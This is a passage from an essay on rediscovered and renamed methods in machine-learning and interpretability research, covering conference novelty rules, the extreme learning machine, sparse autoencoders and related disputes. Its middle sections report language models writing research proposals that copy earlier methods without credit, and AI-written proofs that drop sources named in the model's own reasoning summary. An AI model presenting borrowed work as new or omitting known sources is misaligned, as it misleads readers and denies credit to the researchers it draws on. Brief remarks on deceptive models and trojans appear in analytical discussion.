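A field's size may also slow its progress. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) analyzed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field published more papers, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already highly cited. The list of the most cited papers changed less from year to year, and a new paper was less likely to ever reach it.

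Chu and Evans suggest that researchers with too many papers to read rely on well-known ones and judge new work by how it relates to those. If so, even a good new idea has trouble getting attention. An obscure old paper should have the same trouble, which would make rediscovery more likely.

However, citations are only a rough measure of progress, and Chu and Evans could observe fields growing but not test what would have happened if those fields had stayed small. Their data also end in 2014, before most of the growth in machine learning. Machine learning doesn't fit the pattern very well, since papers such as those on residual networks and the Transformer became some of the most cited in science within a few years. The fall in citation age also suggests that machine learning researchers replace the field's best-known papers quickly, which helps new ideas but makes old ones easier to forget.

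## Whether peer review and search tools catch it

A third view is that incentives cause relabeling. Reviewers want to know what is new about a paper, so authors have a reason to describe it as new. A method with its own short name is easier to cite than a variant of somebody else's. Reviewers with several papers to review in a few weeks also can't search decades of work in other fields. Björnson noticed a similar pressure in signal processing, where unusual solutions are easier to publish.

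Even honest authors have little incentive to search thoroughly for earlier versions of their methods, though many do. Suppose an author thinks there is a 20% chance that an equivalent method already exists, and a 10% chance that reviewers would spot it if it does. If the author doesn't look for it, the chance that reviewers object is only 2%. A thorough search takes weeks, and there is a 20% chance that the author will have to rewrite the paper around a smaller claim.

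Incentives explain relabeling better than they explain rediscovery, since people rediscovered the branching process long before machine learning conferences existed. If incentives do explain relabeling, we should see less of it where authors don't need a new method to get published. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction.

### What conferences ask for

Conferences' written rules demand less novelty than the incentive view suggests. NeurIPS (2026) tells its reviewers that originality "does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method" and that new insight into existing methods is equally valuable. ICML (2026) uses almost the same words. But ICML reviewers also rate originality from 1 to 4, and their instructions give "a paper with well-known results" as an example of a paper that deserves the lowest overall score. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, makes novelty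 one of three main qualities that reviewers grade. The robotics conference CoRL lists "significance and novelty of the results" as criteria in its *instruction for reviews* (2026). An author who openly presents new insight into a known method is therefore within the rules but still risks a low score.

Conferences also decide how recent a paper must be for authors to have an excuse for overlooking it. The rules differ between NeurIPS (2026), ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* and ICLR (2025):

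| Conference | Work too recent to count against a submission | Preprints |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | anything that appeared online after March 1, 2026 | count the same as published papers |
| ICML 2026 | anything made public less than two months before the deadline | count once they have been public for two months |
| ICLR 2026 | anything published less than two months before the deadline | authors need not compare their work with papers that are only on arXiv |

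These rules are mostly about simultaneous discovery, and none of them would excuse an author for missing a journal article from 1976. The ICLR rule is the most lenient. Taken literally, it excuses authors from comparing their work with even a ten-year-old preprint if no journal or conference ever published it. Reviewers can point out such a preprint, but they can't reject a submission for omitting the comparison. NeurIPS requires authors to cite work that influenced them, however recent, and ICML requires them to cite work that "significantly" influenced them.

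Reviewers have to do some of the searching. NeurIPS asks reviewers who say a paper isn't novel to provide references, because authors can't answer a vague complaint. This is fair, but a reviewer who dimly remembers a similar method from a control theory course then has to find it. ICML gives reviewers four weeks. On its five-level confidence scale, even a reviewer who chooses the second-highest level may be "unfamiliar with some pieces of related work".

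ICML tells reviewers who notice a missing reference to consider whether including it would change the paper's conclusions. By this test, leaving out a strong baseline is serious, but leaving out the inventor of a method may be minor, because the experimental results don't depend on who invented it. Schmidhuber's honor code would also treat failing to credit the inventor as serious.

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), an online journal, removes part of the incentive to relabel. Under TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers ask whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some readers would be interested in the findings. They must not reject a paper because its method isn't "novel enough". But TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* rule out papers that "incorrectly claim novelty over existing published work". An author who has rediscovered a method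 can therefore say so and still get published, but risks rejection by calling it new.

This seems better than the usual arrangement, and conferences could copy it without new software. But TMLR still rewards novelty to some extent, since its editors can give a "Featured" certification to papers whose contributions are novel as well as significant. And the rule against false claims works only if a reviewer knows or finds the older method.

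### The extreme learning machine

One disputed name passed review many times. In 2004 Guang-Bin Huang and two colleagues introduced the "extreme learning machine", and they described it at length in a journal article two years later. It is a neural network with one hidden layer. The computer chooses the weights of the hidden units at random and never changes them, so training only has to find the weights β that combine the hidden units' outputs:

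β = H⁺T

Each row of H contains the hidden units' outputs for one training example, T contains the correct answers, and H⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of H. This is the minimum-norm regression in which earlier researchers had found the double descent peak.

For example, suppose there is one input x, and the two hidden units happen to compute max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1). The correct answer is 1 when x is 1, and 3 when x is 2. When x is 1, the hidden units output 1 and 0, so β₁ must be 1. When x is 2, they output 2 and 1, so 2β₁ + β₂ = 3 and β₂ is also 1. Training is then complete, without backpropagation or repeated passes through the data.

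In 2008 Lipo Wang and Chunru Wan argued in a letter to *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks* that the method didn't need a new name, because David Broomhead and David Lowe, and later Yoh-Han Pao and colleagues, had already proposed its essence. The journal printed a reply in which Huang maintained that the methods were different. Wouter Schmidt, Martin Kraaijveld and Robert Duin had also published a close precedent.

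| Earlier network | Main difference from the extreme learning machine |
|---|---|
| Broomhead and Lowe, 1988 | each hidden unit measures the distance to a fixed point, often one of the training examples |
| Schmidt, Kraaijveld and Duin, 1992 | adds a constant to the output |
| Pao and colleagues, 1994 | also connects the inputs directly to the output |

In the example above, Pao's network would compute β₁h₁ + β₂h₂ + dx, where h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the hidden units and d is the weight on the direct connection. Setting d to 0 gives Huang's network, as does setting the constant to 0 in the 1992 network. The basic extreme learning machine is therefore a special case of two older designs, and Wang and Wan seem to have been right about the name.

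Huang and his colleagues did add a proof that networks with many kinds of random hidden units can approximate any continuous function. Boris Igelnik and Pao had proved a similar theorem in 1995 for a narrower class of networks. Huang also did far more than the earlier inventors to get people to use the method.

Peer review worked in the sense that a journal published the objection and the reply side by side, but by then the name had spread, and people kept using it. The 2006 article has more than ten thousand citations. Someone who learns the method from one of the citing papers may never see the objection, a two-page letter in a different journal.

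### Acronyms that few people reuse

Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, measured changes in the field's naming habits by counting acronyms in NeurIPS paper titles. The rate rose from 0.33 acronyms per 100 words in 1987 to 3.21 in 2024. If titles average about nine words, that is about 3 acronyms per 100 titles in 1987 and 29 in 2024.

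Few of these names become widely used. Rangarajan and Krishnan counted how often each acronym occurred in a collection of abstracts. In machine learning, 88 to 89% of acronyms occurred fewer than ten times, compared with 79% in an earlier study of all sciences. The gap is smaller within arXiv, where the figure for papers outside machine learning was about 83%.

Medical abstracts contain more acronyms than NeurIPS abstracts, at 4.3 per 100 words against 2.8. But many medical acronyms are standard, such as RCT for "randomized controlled trial", which readers learn once and meet again in thousands of papers. Machine learning has grown so fast that many of its acronyms are only a few years old. Other authors have had little time to reuse them, which may partly explain why fewer have become standard.

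The figures support one part of the incentive view, that authors increasingly coin their own names. They are not evidence of rediscovery, because a count of acronyms includes new names for both old and new methods. An acronym's popularity doesn't show whether the method is new either, since a method that nobody mentions again may be original, and the acronym "ELM", for extreme learning machine, is popular even though the method has precedents.

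The count is also a rough measure of naming. The software counted a word as an acronym if it had at least two capital letters and if capitals made up at least half of its letters and digits. It counted "GPU", a standard term for a kind of computer chip, but missed invented names such as "Adam" and "ResNet".

### Copied ideas in AI-written research

Language models can now write research proposals and whole papers, which creates another source of relabeled methods. ICML (2026) complains that some authors submit many small variations on one theme, and says that generative AI makes this worse. It now treats all of an author's submissions to the conference as prior work for one another.

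Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 documents that language models had written. Thirty-six were new proposals, which Gupta and Pruthi generated on topics that the experts knew well. The other 14 were examples that earlier research teams had published to show what their systems could do. Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to assume that each document was copied and to search for the original. The experts then gave it a score:

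- 5 if the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step
- 4 if much of it combined two or three earlier papers
- 3 if it was fairly similar to existing methods but didn't correspond exactly to any small set of papers
- 2 if the similarity was very slight
- 1 if it was completely original

Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and emailed the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed it in 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. Seven of the 12 had a score of 5. Including cases where Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors, the total was 18, or 36%. Only two documents got a score of 1.

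One document with a score of 5 proposed "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", which measures how sure a language model is of an answer by asking it the same question several times and checking how well the answers agree. A 2023 paper had already proposed this, and each step of the new method corresponded to a step in the old one. For example, the AI-written document's "resonance graph" corresponded to the 2023 paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how similar each answer is to every other. An earlier team had presented this proposal as an example of good AI-written work, and the experts in that team's study had not noticed the match.

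The 24% figure may be too high, because the experts were told to expect copying and may have given high scores as a result. The researchers who wrote the earlier papers corrected some of this by lowering four scores by at least two points, but they might also overestimate how much was copied from their own work. A score of 4 is weaker evidence than a score of 5, since ICML accepts that a creative combination of existing ideas can be original, though its author should still credit the parts.

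More importantly, Gupta and Pruthi didn't give the experts any human-written documents. If suspicious experts spent as long on 50 human proposals, they would find some matches there too, but nobody knows how many. The new proposals came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the rate for current models could be quite different.

Calling the matches plagiarism also raises the question of whether the language model drew on the original papers. The experts considered only papers available by April 2024, when the model's training data ended, so the model may have processed the originals during training. But a match doesn't show whether it reproduced them or put the same method together from more general knowledge. The nearest equivalent in human authors is cryptomnesia, in which a person mistakes a forgotten memory for a new idea.

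### Why the detectors failed

The system that wrote the new proposals had its own check for copying, which searched Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and used a language model to compare each proposal with the ten most relevant results. This check removed only about 1% of proposals, and every document that later scored 5 had passed a check of this kind.

To find out why, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. They then tested whether language models could detect the copying:

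| What the detector could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| the proposal and the original paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| the proposal and a search of Semantic Scholar | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| the proposal only | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models were good at recognizing a copy when they had the original next to it, so the main difficulty was finding the original. GPT-4o wrote the disguised versions, which may explain its better result in the last row. On a smaller set of 36 proposals, the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin and the academic search system OpenScholar caught none. Turnitin looks for matching text, and a disguised method may share no sentences with its source.

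Human reviewers face the same difficulty. They can compare two papers in an afternoon once they have both, but first they have to suspect that the second one exists.

### Sources missing from OpenAI's proofs

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related problems. They include proofs of some of the best-known conjectures in mathematics. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) examined 38 of the families to find out which of their techniques were new. An AI system read each family, picked out up to three important techniques and compared them with earlier work.

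Xie found that several manuscripts used techniques closely related to earlier work that they didn't cite, and named six examples. In at least two, the summary of the model's reasoning mentioned the earlier source, but the finished paper left it out.

One of these two is about the relativistic Vlasov–Maxwell equations, which describe a cloud of charged particles moving in the electric and magnetic fields that the particles themselves produce. OpenAI's model proved that if the cloud starts in a smooth state, it stays smooth forever. The main worry is that a particle's momentum might become infinite in a finite time. The proof limits the total push on a particle over a short interval instead of the force at each moment, because pushes in opposite directions partly cancel. It follows that a particle with momentum P needs a time of at least

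c / log P

to double its momentum, where c is a constant. After k doublings, log P is roughly proportional to k, so the total time grows at least like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which increases without limit. The momentum therefore can't become infinite in a finite time.

The mathematicians Christophe Cheverry and Slim Ibrahim had already used a related way of adding up the force over time. The reasoning summary cites their work six times, but the paper doesn't cite it. Xie concludes that the proof combines known tools with one new element, a way of counting changes of direction.

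The other manuscript proves the Mézard–Parisi formula, which comes from the physics of disordered magnets. Two earlier papers, one by Mourrat and Panchenko and one by Barbier and Panchenko, appear in the reasoning summary but not in the manuscript.

The proofs are just as correct without these citations, and the results are new even where a technique isn't. But the citations would help readers understand the argument, and would credit the people who did the earlier work. For example, mathematicians who want to extend the Vlasov–Maxwell proof would probably like to know that Cheverry and Ibrahim had worked on a similar idea.

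Unlike most cases in this field, these two come with some record of what the author had come across. The summaries show that the author knew of the earlier work, so the omissions aren't rediscoveries. The omissions should also be easy to prevent, since a program could list every paper named in the reasoning and flag those missing from the bibliography.

Xie's examples don't give a rate. The 38 families were chosen because their problems were famous, and for some of them the AI system compared the techniques only with papers it retrieved directly and with its prior knowledge. One of the omitted sources, a paper by Alman and Li, appeared in 2026, so it might count as contemporaneous under conference rules.

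### How well AI finds earlier work

AI systems have also found many forgotten results. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten that the site listed as "open", which meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. One of the solutions was in a 2003 paper that named Erdős in its title. When an OpenAI executive announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved the ten problems, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation".

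Although the announcement was wrong, the search was useful because it found papers that none of the specialists who regularly visit Bloom's site had pointed out. In January 2026, researchers using Google's Gemini reported a more systematic attempt on 700 problems listed as open. They settled 13, five with solutions that seemed new and eight by finding solutions in the literature. They also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model presents as new a proof it learned in training. Both results predate the current models, which are much better at mathematics.

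An existing solution to an Erdős problem is easier to search for than an earlier version of most machine learning methods, because the problem has a short, precise statement that specifies exactly what a solution must prove. No such statement specifies what would make another method equivalent, and different fields may describe the same method differently.

*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to find the sources of fake papers. Language models made each fake paper by merging two to four real ones, and six teams had to find the originals among 100,000 articles. For 200 fake papers, the best system ranked 85% of the originals among its first ten results and 96% among its first hundred. It searched for each sentence of the fake paper separately, which worked better than searching for longer passages.

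An ordinary keyword search, which gives more weight to rare words, found 58% of the originals in its first ten results, while a search that compares the meaning of whole texts found 45%. Greiner-Petter and colleagues think keyword search did well because specialized terms often survive even heavy paraphrasing.

This is a problem for finding relabeled methods, because relabeling changes the specialized terms. A paper on the "transmit Wiener filter" and one on "signal-to-leakage-and-noise ratio beamforming" may describe the same formula but share few rare words. The organizers had also picked fake papers that still contained traces of their sources. On 543 less carefully selected ones, the best system found 80% of the originals in its first ten results. The novelty metrics that Liu and Zhai tested had similar trouble with reworded and scattered claims.

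To find old methods under new names, a model probably has to work out what a method does and then describe it in another field's terms. Current models' extensive knowledge of statistics, physics and control theory should make them better at this than a typical reviewer, but neither the contest nor the searches for Erdős solutions tested this ability.

### Term lists and glossaries

Rangarajan and Krishnan propose that NeurIPS limit each abstract to two new acronyms, not counting those on a list of approved terms. Authors would also submit a glossary of every acronym in the paper, with its full form and how they use it. Rangarajan and Krishnan respond to the worry that such rules would stifle creativity by pointing out that leading medical journals have had strict style guides for decades.

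This might make papers easier to read, but it would do little about relabeling. A relabeled method needs only one new name, so "ELM" would have been well within the limit. The glossary would be more useful if it also included older names. Someone searching for "random vector functional link network", the name of Pao's method, could then find papers on extreme learning machines, and vice versa. Authors can't list an older name they don't know, but readers could add it later.

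They also propose that authors identify the three earlier works a reader most needs to understand the paper. This would give reviewers an obvious place to start comparing. However, Rangarajan and Krishnan would count the policy a success if the average number of citations stopped rising or fell. Authors who want a shorter bibliography may well cut older works first, such as a 1970s thesis. The average NeurIPS paper already cites 55 works, five times as many as in 1987. Longer lists haven't prevented omissions, but shortening them won't help reviewers notice what is missing.

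### A place to publish corrections

Wang and Wan could publish their objection because journals print letters. Machine learning conferences have no regular counterpart, and in 2025 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that they create a track for refutations and critiques. Such a track would give people a reason to write up an equivalence they had noticed, since the write-up would count as a publication.

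Some of this work fits existing paper categories. NeurIPS accepts papers on negative results, but they must contradict something widely believed, and a finding that a method dates from 1992 may not be surprising enough. TMLR welcomes surveys that draw new connections and has a certification for papers that reproduce earlier results and add analysis. Journals have considered stricter rules for algorithms named after animals.

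The main weakness of published corrections is that they don't reach the people who need them. Researchers kept using the name "extreme learning machine" after Wang and Wan's letter, and "double descent" spread mostly without the history that Loog and colleagues had supplied within a year. A correction would help more if it appeared on the page of the paper it corrects. Conferences that publish their reviews online could add a link there to the older work.

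### Automated novelty checks

A conference could also run every submission through a system like OpenNovelty, which looks for earlier papers that match the submission's claims. Because most papers are not rediscoveries, false alarms could easily outnumber correct flags. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 submissions repeat an existing method. If the system catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,700, it will flag 240 rediscoveries and 970 other papers. Only about one flag in five would be correct, so a flag alone would not justify rejecting a paper.

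A flag is much more useful if it comes with the older paper and a short comparison of the two methods. Gupta and Pruthi's tests showed that judging a match is easier than finding one. A reviewer could quickly dismiss most false alarms and, when the match was real, give the authors the reference that NeurIPS already requires.

Confidentiality rules limit who can use a language model to check whether a submission's method is already known. NeurIPS forbids reviewers from sharing submissions with language models it hasn't approved. Under ICML's *LLM Policy*, authors can require their reviewers to follow the stricter of two policies on using these models. A conference would therefore have to provide the checking tool itself, or authors could run one before they submit.

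The second option seems better because at that stage authors can still compare their method with the old one, borrow its theorems, and describe their contribution accurately. It also makes searching much faster, which weakens the excuse that a proper search takes weeks. Authors who find a match could still ignore it and hope that no reviewer runs the same search, but they have less reason to if the conference also runs one and if reviewers, like TMLR's, can accept a paper whose method is old.

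## Interpretability research and the methods it renamed

Developers design how a neural network learns, but not what it learns, so they usually can't say how it arrives at an answer. This worries AI safety researchers, because a model might behave well in tests for reasons that won't hold later. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), people who understood a model's insides could monitor it for signs of dangerous reasoning, change its internal mechanisms to correct its behavior, and predict what it would do in untested situations.

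Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behavior in terms of its internal computations. The term also refers to the community that formed around it, largely among people concerned about AI safety. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were already doing similar work, and some complained that the newcomers were reinventing it.

### Two communities studying the same models

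Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that people use "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways:

- Narrow technical: research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a model that turn inputs into outputs.
- Broad technical: any research that describes a model's internals, such as its weights or its activations (the values its units output).
- Narrow cultural: any research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community.
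- Broad cultural: all research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

Under the narrow cultural meaning, two papers that use the same method can differ in whether they are "mechanistic", depending on who wrote them.

By 2016, NLP researchers were publishing studies of what neural networks learn about grammar. They started a workshop on the subject in 2018, and the field's main conference added an interpretability track in 2020.

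Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, in a series of articles about networks that recognize images. In computer vision, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer, and researchers were starting to distrust them. Olah wanted a name for a different approach, tracing how neurons work together in small "circuits". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the approach was new and important within computer vision. But several of the researchers involved then moved to Anthropic and in 2021 turned to language models, where NLP researchers had been pursuing similar goals for about five years.

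Many people who joined mechanistic interpretability came from outside NLP, often because they feared that language models might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing more widely, in case the findings helped others build more dangerous AI. As a result, many NLP researchers didn't know this community existed. Newcomers also had little chance to learn about NLP research, since popular guides often began their history of the subject in 2021 or 2022.

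The two groups came into contact when mechanistic interpretability researchers began submitting to academic conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, who cofounded the NLP workshop, complained in 2023 that one paper ignored about five years of earlier work. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Both comments were social media posts, so they are better evidence that some researchers were irritated than of how much the work overlapped.

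*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) says that the clash eventually led to a productive exchange. It also says that researchers now often classify probing as mechanistic, although probing is older than the term. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that many NLP researchers have adopted the label themselves, partly because students and funders like it. This relabeling is unusual because the people who already had the methods took up the newcomers' name for them.

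### Superposition and entanglement

In 2023, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued that the safety community had reinvented, reframed or renamed existing work on several subjects. He had often heard its members advise junior researchers to start projects instead of concentrating on reading.

His most detailed example concerns polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. In 2017 Olah and colleagues described one that seemed to respond to cats, foxes and the hoods of cars. A possible explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap.

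For example, two neurons can represent three features if the directions point outward like a three-pointed star:

- d₁ = (1, 0)
- d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A feature's reading, which measures how strongly it is present, is the dot product of its direction with the activations, with negative results set to zero. If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two features are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for each is only 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. It also makes the neurons polysemantic, since the first neuron's activation depends on all three features.

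Casper pointed to older names for these ideas. In 2012 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues discussed "entangled" representations, whose units mix separate factors such as an object's shape and the lighting. In 1989 Simon Thorpe used the term "distributed coding" for representing more concepts than there are dimensions. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 1981 paper in which Hinton suggested that a network's representations need not line up with single neurons.

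The closest match in wording is from 2016, when Sanjeev Arora and his coauthors studied the vectors that language software uses to represent words. They found that the vector for a word with several meanings, such as "tie", is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the separate meanings. They called such words "polysemous" and said that the meanings were in "superposition".

A polysemantic neuron is much the same thing as an entangled unit, but superposition is a special case of entanglement, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose two neurons represent two features, with the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both features, so the representation is entangled. Yet the directions are at right angles, so rotating the axes separates the features completely. If the two neurons represented three features, no rotation could give each feature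 its own neuron. Thorpe had already described the central idea of superposition.

Casper said that Olah's 2020 article mentioned research on entanglement without citing any, but that a 2022 paper from Anthropic discussed earlier work much more thoroughly. The 2022 paper also added to that work by training very small networks and showing that they start to use superposition when each feature is rarely present.

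### Contrast-consistent search and probing

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. To test whether a language model represents the tense of a sentence, for example, a researcher can record its activations x for many labeled sentences and fit a logistic regression:

p = σ(w·x + b)

Here p is the estimated probability that the sentence is in the past tense, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe works on new sentences, the activations contain information about tense.

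In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, which looks for a model's internal representation of truth without needing anyone to label statements as true or false. It turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer. A probe gives them the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Since exactly one statement is true, the probabilities should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0. Training therefore minimizes

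(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

This comes to 0.01 if the probe gives 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 if it gives 0.5 to both, and 1.45 if it gives 0.9 to both.

Casper thought the method was promising but would have called it "contrastive probing". He said the paper hardly engaged with research on probes, some of which had also worked without labels. His complaint is mostly about the name and citations, and he didn't point to an earlier method with the same formula. The method does share an idea with earlier probing, since its classifier is an ordinary linear probe with a different training objective.

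NLP researchers had also learned that a probe can find information that a model contains but doesn't use. Any property that belongs to exactly one of the two statements, not just truth, would satisfy the formula. If a text describes someone's opinions, for instance, the probe might learn which answer that person would give.

### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction test a hypothesis about how a network works by copying activations from one run to another. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks one part of it stores the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3, but replaces that part's activations with those from a run on 4 + 5 + 6. If the hypothesis is right, that part now stores 9 and the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12.

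Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed causal abstraction for neural networks, using a theory that Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern published in 2019. Under its basic test, a simple description of a network is a good abstraction if it correctly predicts the effects of changes to the network's internal activations.

The safety organization Redwood Research proposed causal scrubbing in 2022 to test hypotheses about what the parts of a network compute. The researcher replaces a part's activations with those from another run that should be equivalent for that part under the hypothesis. For example, if one part adds the first two of three numbers, its activations from 0 + 3 + 8 can be copied into the run on 1 + 2 + 3, and the answer should still be 6, because the first two numbers add up to 3 in both. The researcher also replaces everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis, then measures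 how much of the network's performance remains.

A single swap in causal scrubbing is a special case of Geiger's test in which the predicted result is no change. But causal scrubbing makes many swaps at once and scores average performance, so the full methods share only an idea.

A reader of Casper's list suggested this connection but said he hadn't looked at it closely. Some people used causal scrubbing to search for parts of a network that they could remove without changing its behavior, and Casper himself considered this a form of network compression. He warned that such a search can find a small network that does the task even if the full network does it in another way. Researchers had shown in 2020 that merely deleting weights from a random network can leave one that performs a task.

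### Activation patching

Activation patching uses the same kind of copying to find where a model keeps some piece of information. For example, suppose a language model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and gives "Paris" a probability of 80%. When it reads "The Colosseum is in", the probability of "Paris" is 5%. A researcher copies the activations of one layer from the first run to the second, and the probability rises to 50%. The patch has restored

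(50 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 60%

of the difference, so this layer probably carries much of the information about which building the sentence is about.

In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda credited activation patching to a paper that Kevin Meng and colleagues published that year. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Jesse Vig and colleagues, and separately Geiger and colleagues, had applied the method to neural networks in 2020. The versions share a central operation but differ in some details. For its second run, for instance, Meng's group added random noise to the subject of the sentence instead of using another sentence.

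This is misplaced credit rather than rediscovery, because the 2022 paper cites Vig's. The guide omits that citation, much as papers that mention the Kalman filter often cite only a later textbook.

### The replies to Casper

In the same list, Casper argued that explaining a network by its circuits requires something much like program synthesis, a field that studies how to write programs automatically. He also argued that fixing a deceptive model is almost the same technical problem as removing a trojan, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off.

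One commenter replied that interpretability researchers might well learn from program synthesis, but that "reinventing" was far too strong a word for their failure to do so. This seems right, because although the two fields share a problem, Casper didn't show that anyone had rediscovered a specific program synthesis method. Another commenter said that a trojan makes a model behave very differently when the trigger appears, while deception depends on the model's reasoning and may not produce such an obvious change. The comparison may still be useful, but it shows at most a shared idea.

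A third commenter strongly disagreed with the whole complaint, arguing that reframing and reinventing things are valuable. Casper replied that he knew of no good argument for this and asked to hear one. One argument is that a new name can show people what to do with an old idea, as "backpropagation" did. The word "superposition" may have helped similarly, because it makes people ask how many features fit into a space, while "entanglement" suggests that they need only find the right axes. However, researchers can get this benefit and still cite Bengio's and Thorpe's work.

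### How sparse autoencoders work

If a network stores features as overlapping directions, one could try to find the directions and read the features off. This is the purpose of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. From the activations x, it first computes a long list of feature strengths:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

W and b contain weights that the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The SAE then tries to rebuild x as a weighted sum of directions, plus a constant that I leave out here for simplicity:

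x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term makes the copy accurate. The second, which λ scales, makes the SAE use as few features as it can.

The three-pointed star shows why the second term is necessary. The activations (1, 0) equal d₁, but they also equal 2d₁ + d₂ + d₃, because d₂ and d₃ add up to (−1, 0). Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favors the simpler one. In practice, an SAE often has 16 to 64 times as many features as the activations have dimensions. Researchers usually ask a language model to label each feature from the texts that activate it most. They can also try to steer the larger model by strengthening a feature while that model writes.

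SAEs became popular after two groups, one of them at Anthropic, used them in 2023 to find easily interpretable features in small language models, such as one for legal language. Other laboratories followed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in a progress report that its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic research on them.

The idea is much older. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse coding to describe small patches of photographs as sums of a few learned patterns. Sparse coding has essentially the same objective as an SAE, but it searches for the best z for each input separately, while an SAE computes z in one step. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) credits SAEs to Andrew Ng's 2011 lecture notes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of such methods on language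 models to Sanjeev Arora's work on word vectors and a 2021 study of Transformers.

Sparse autoencoders are an openly acknowledged adaptation of known methods. The title of Anthropic's 2023 paper, "Towards Monosemanticity: Decomposing Language Models With Dictionary Learning", includes an established name for finding a set of directions that can be combined to approximate the data.

### Tests against simpler methods

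Nobody has a list of the features that a language model uses, so researchers can't check directly whether an SAE has found them. They can instead test whether the SAE helps with a practical task. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each of the four layers studied.

One task was to detect whether a text involves a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The score was the probability that a method ranked a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. The other task was to steer a model to bring up the concept while following an unrelated instruction in fluent English. Another language model graded the results from 0 to 2.

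| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| asking a language model in words (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, with labeled examples used to pick the feature | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The difference in means is the average activation for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. It is a special case of the linear discriminant that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936, which also accounts for how the activations vary around their averages. This simple method beat SAEs at both tasks.

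The SAE's low detection score seems to come largely from bad labels, since the score rose to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used examples instead of labels to pick the feature. Even then, the SAE did only about as well as counting words, though word counts may have worked unusually well because a language model wrote the test texts. The linear probe was worse than the SAE at steering, so a method that detects a concept well may not be good at changing a model's behavior.

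Kantamneni and colleagues tested detection more thoroughly, with 113 datasets and five standard kinds of classifier. They asked whether someone who already had these classifiers would benefit from adding an SAE probe. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on new examples. With plenty of data, they picked the SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance was slightly lower than without the SAE probes.

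SAEs were expected to help more in difficult conditions, such as when there were few examples or many wrong labels, but they gave no average improvement there either. When the test examples differed from the training examples, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French translations.

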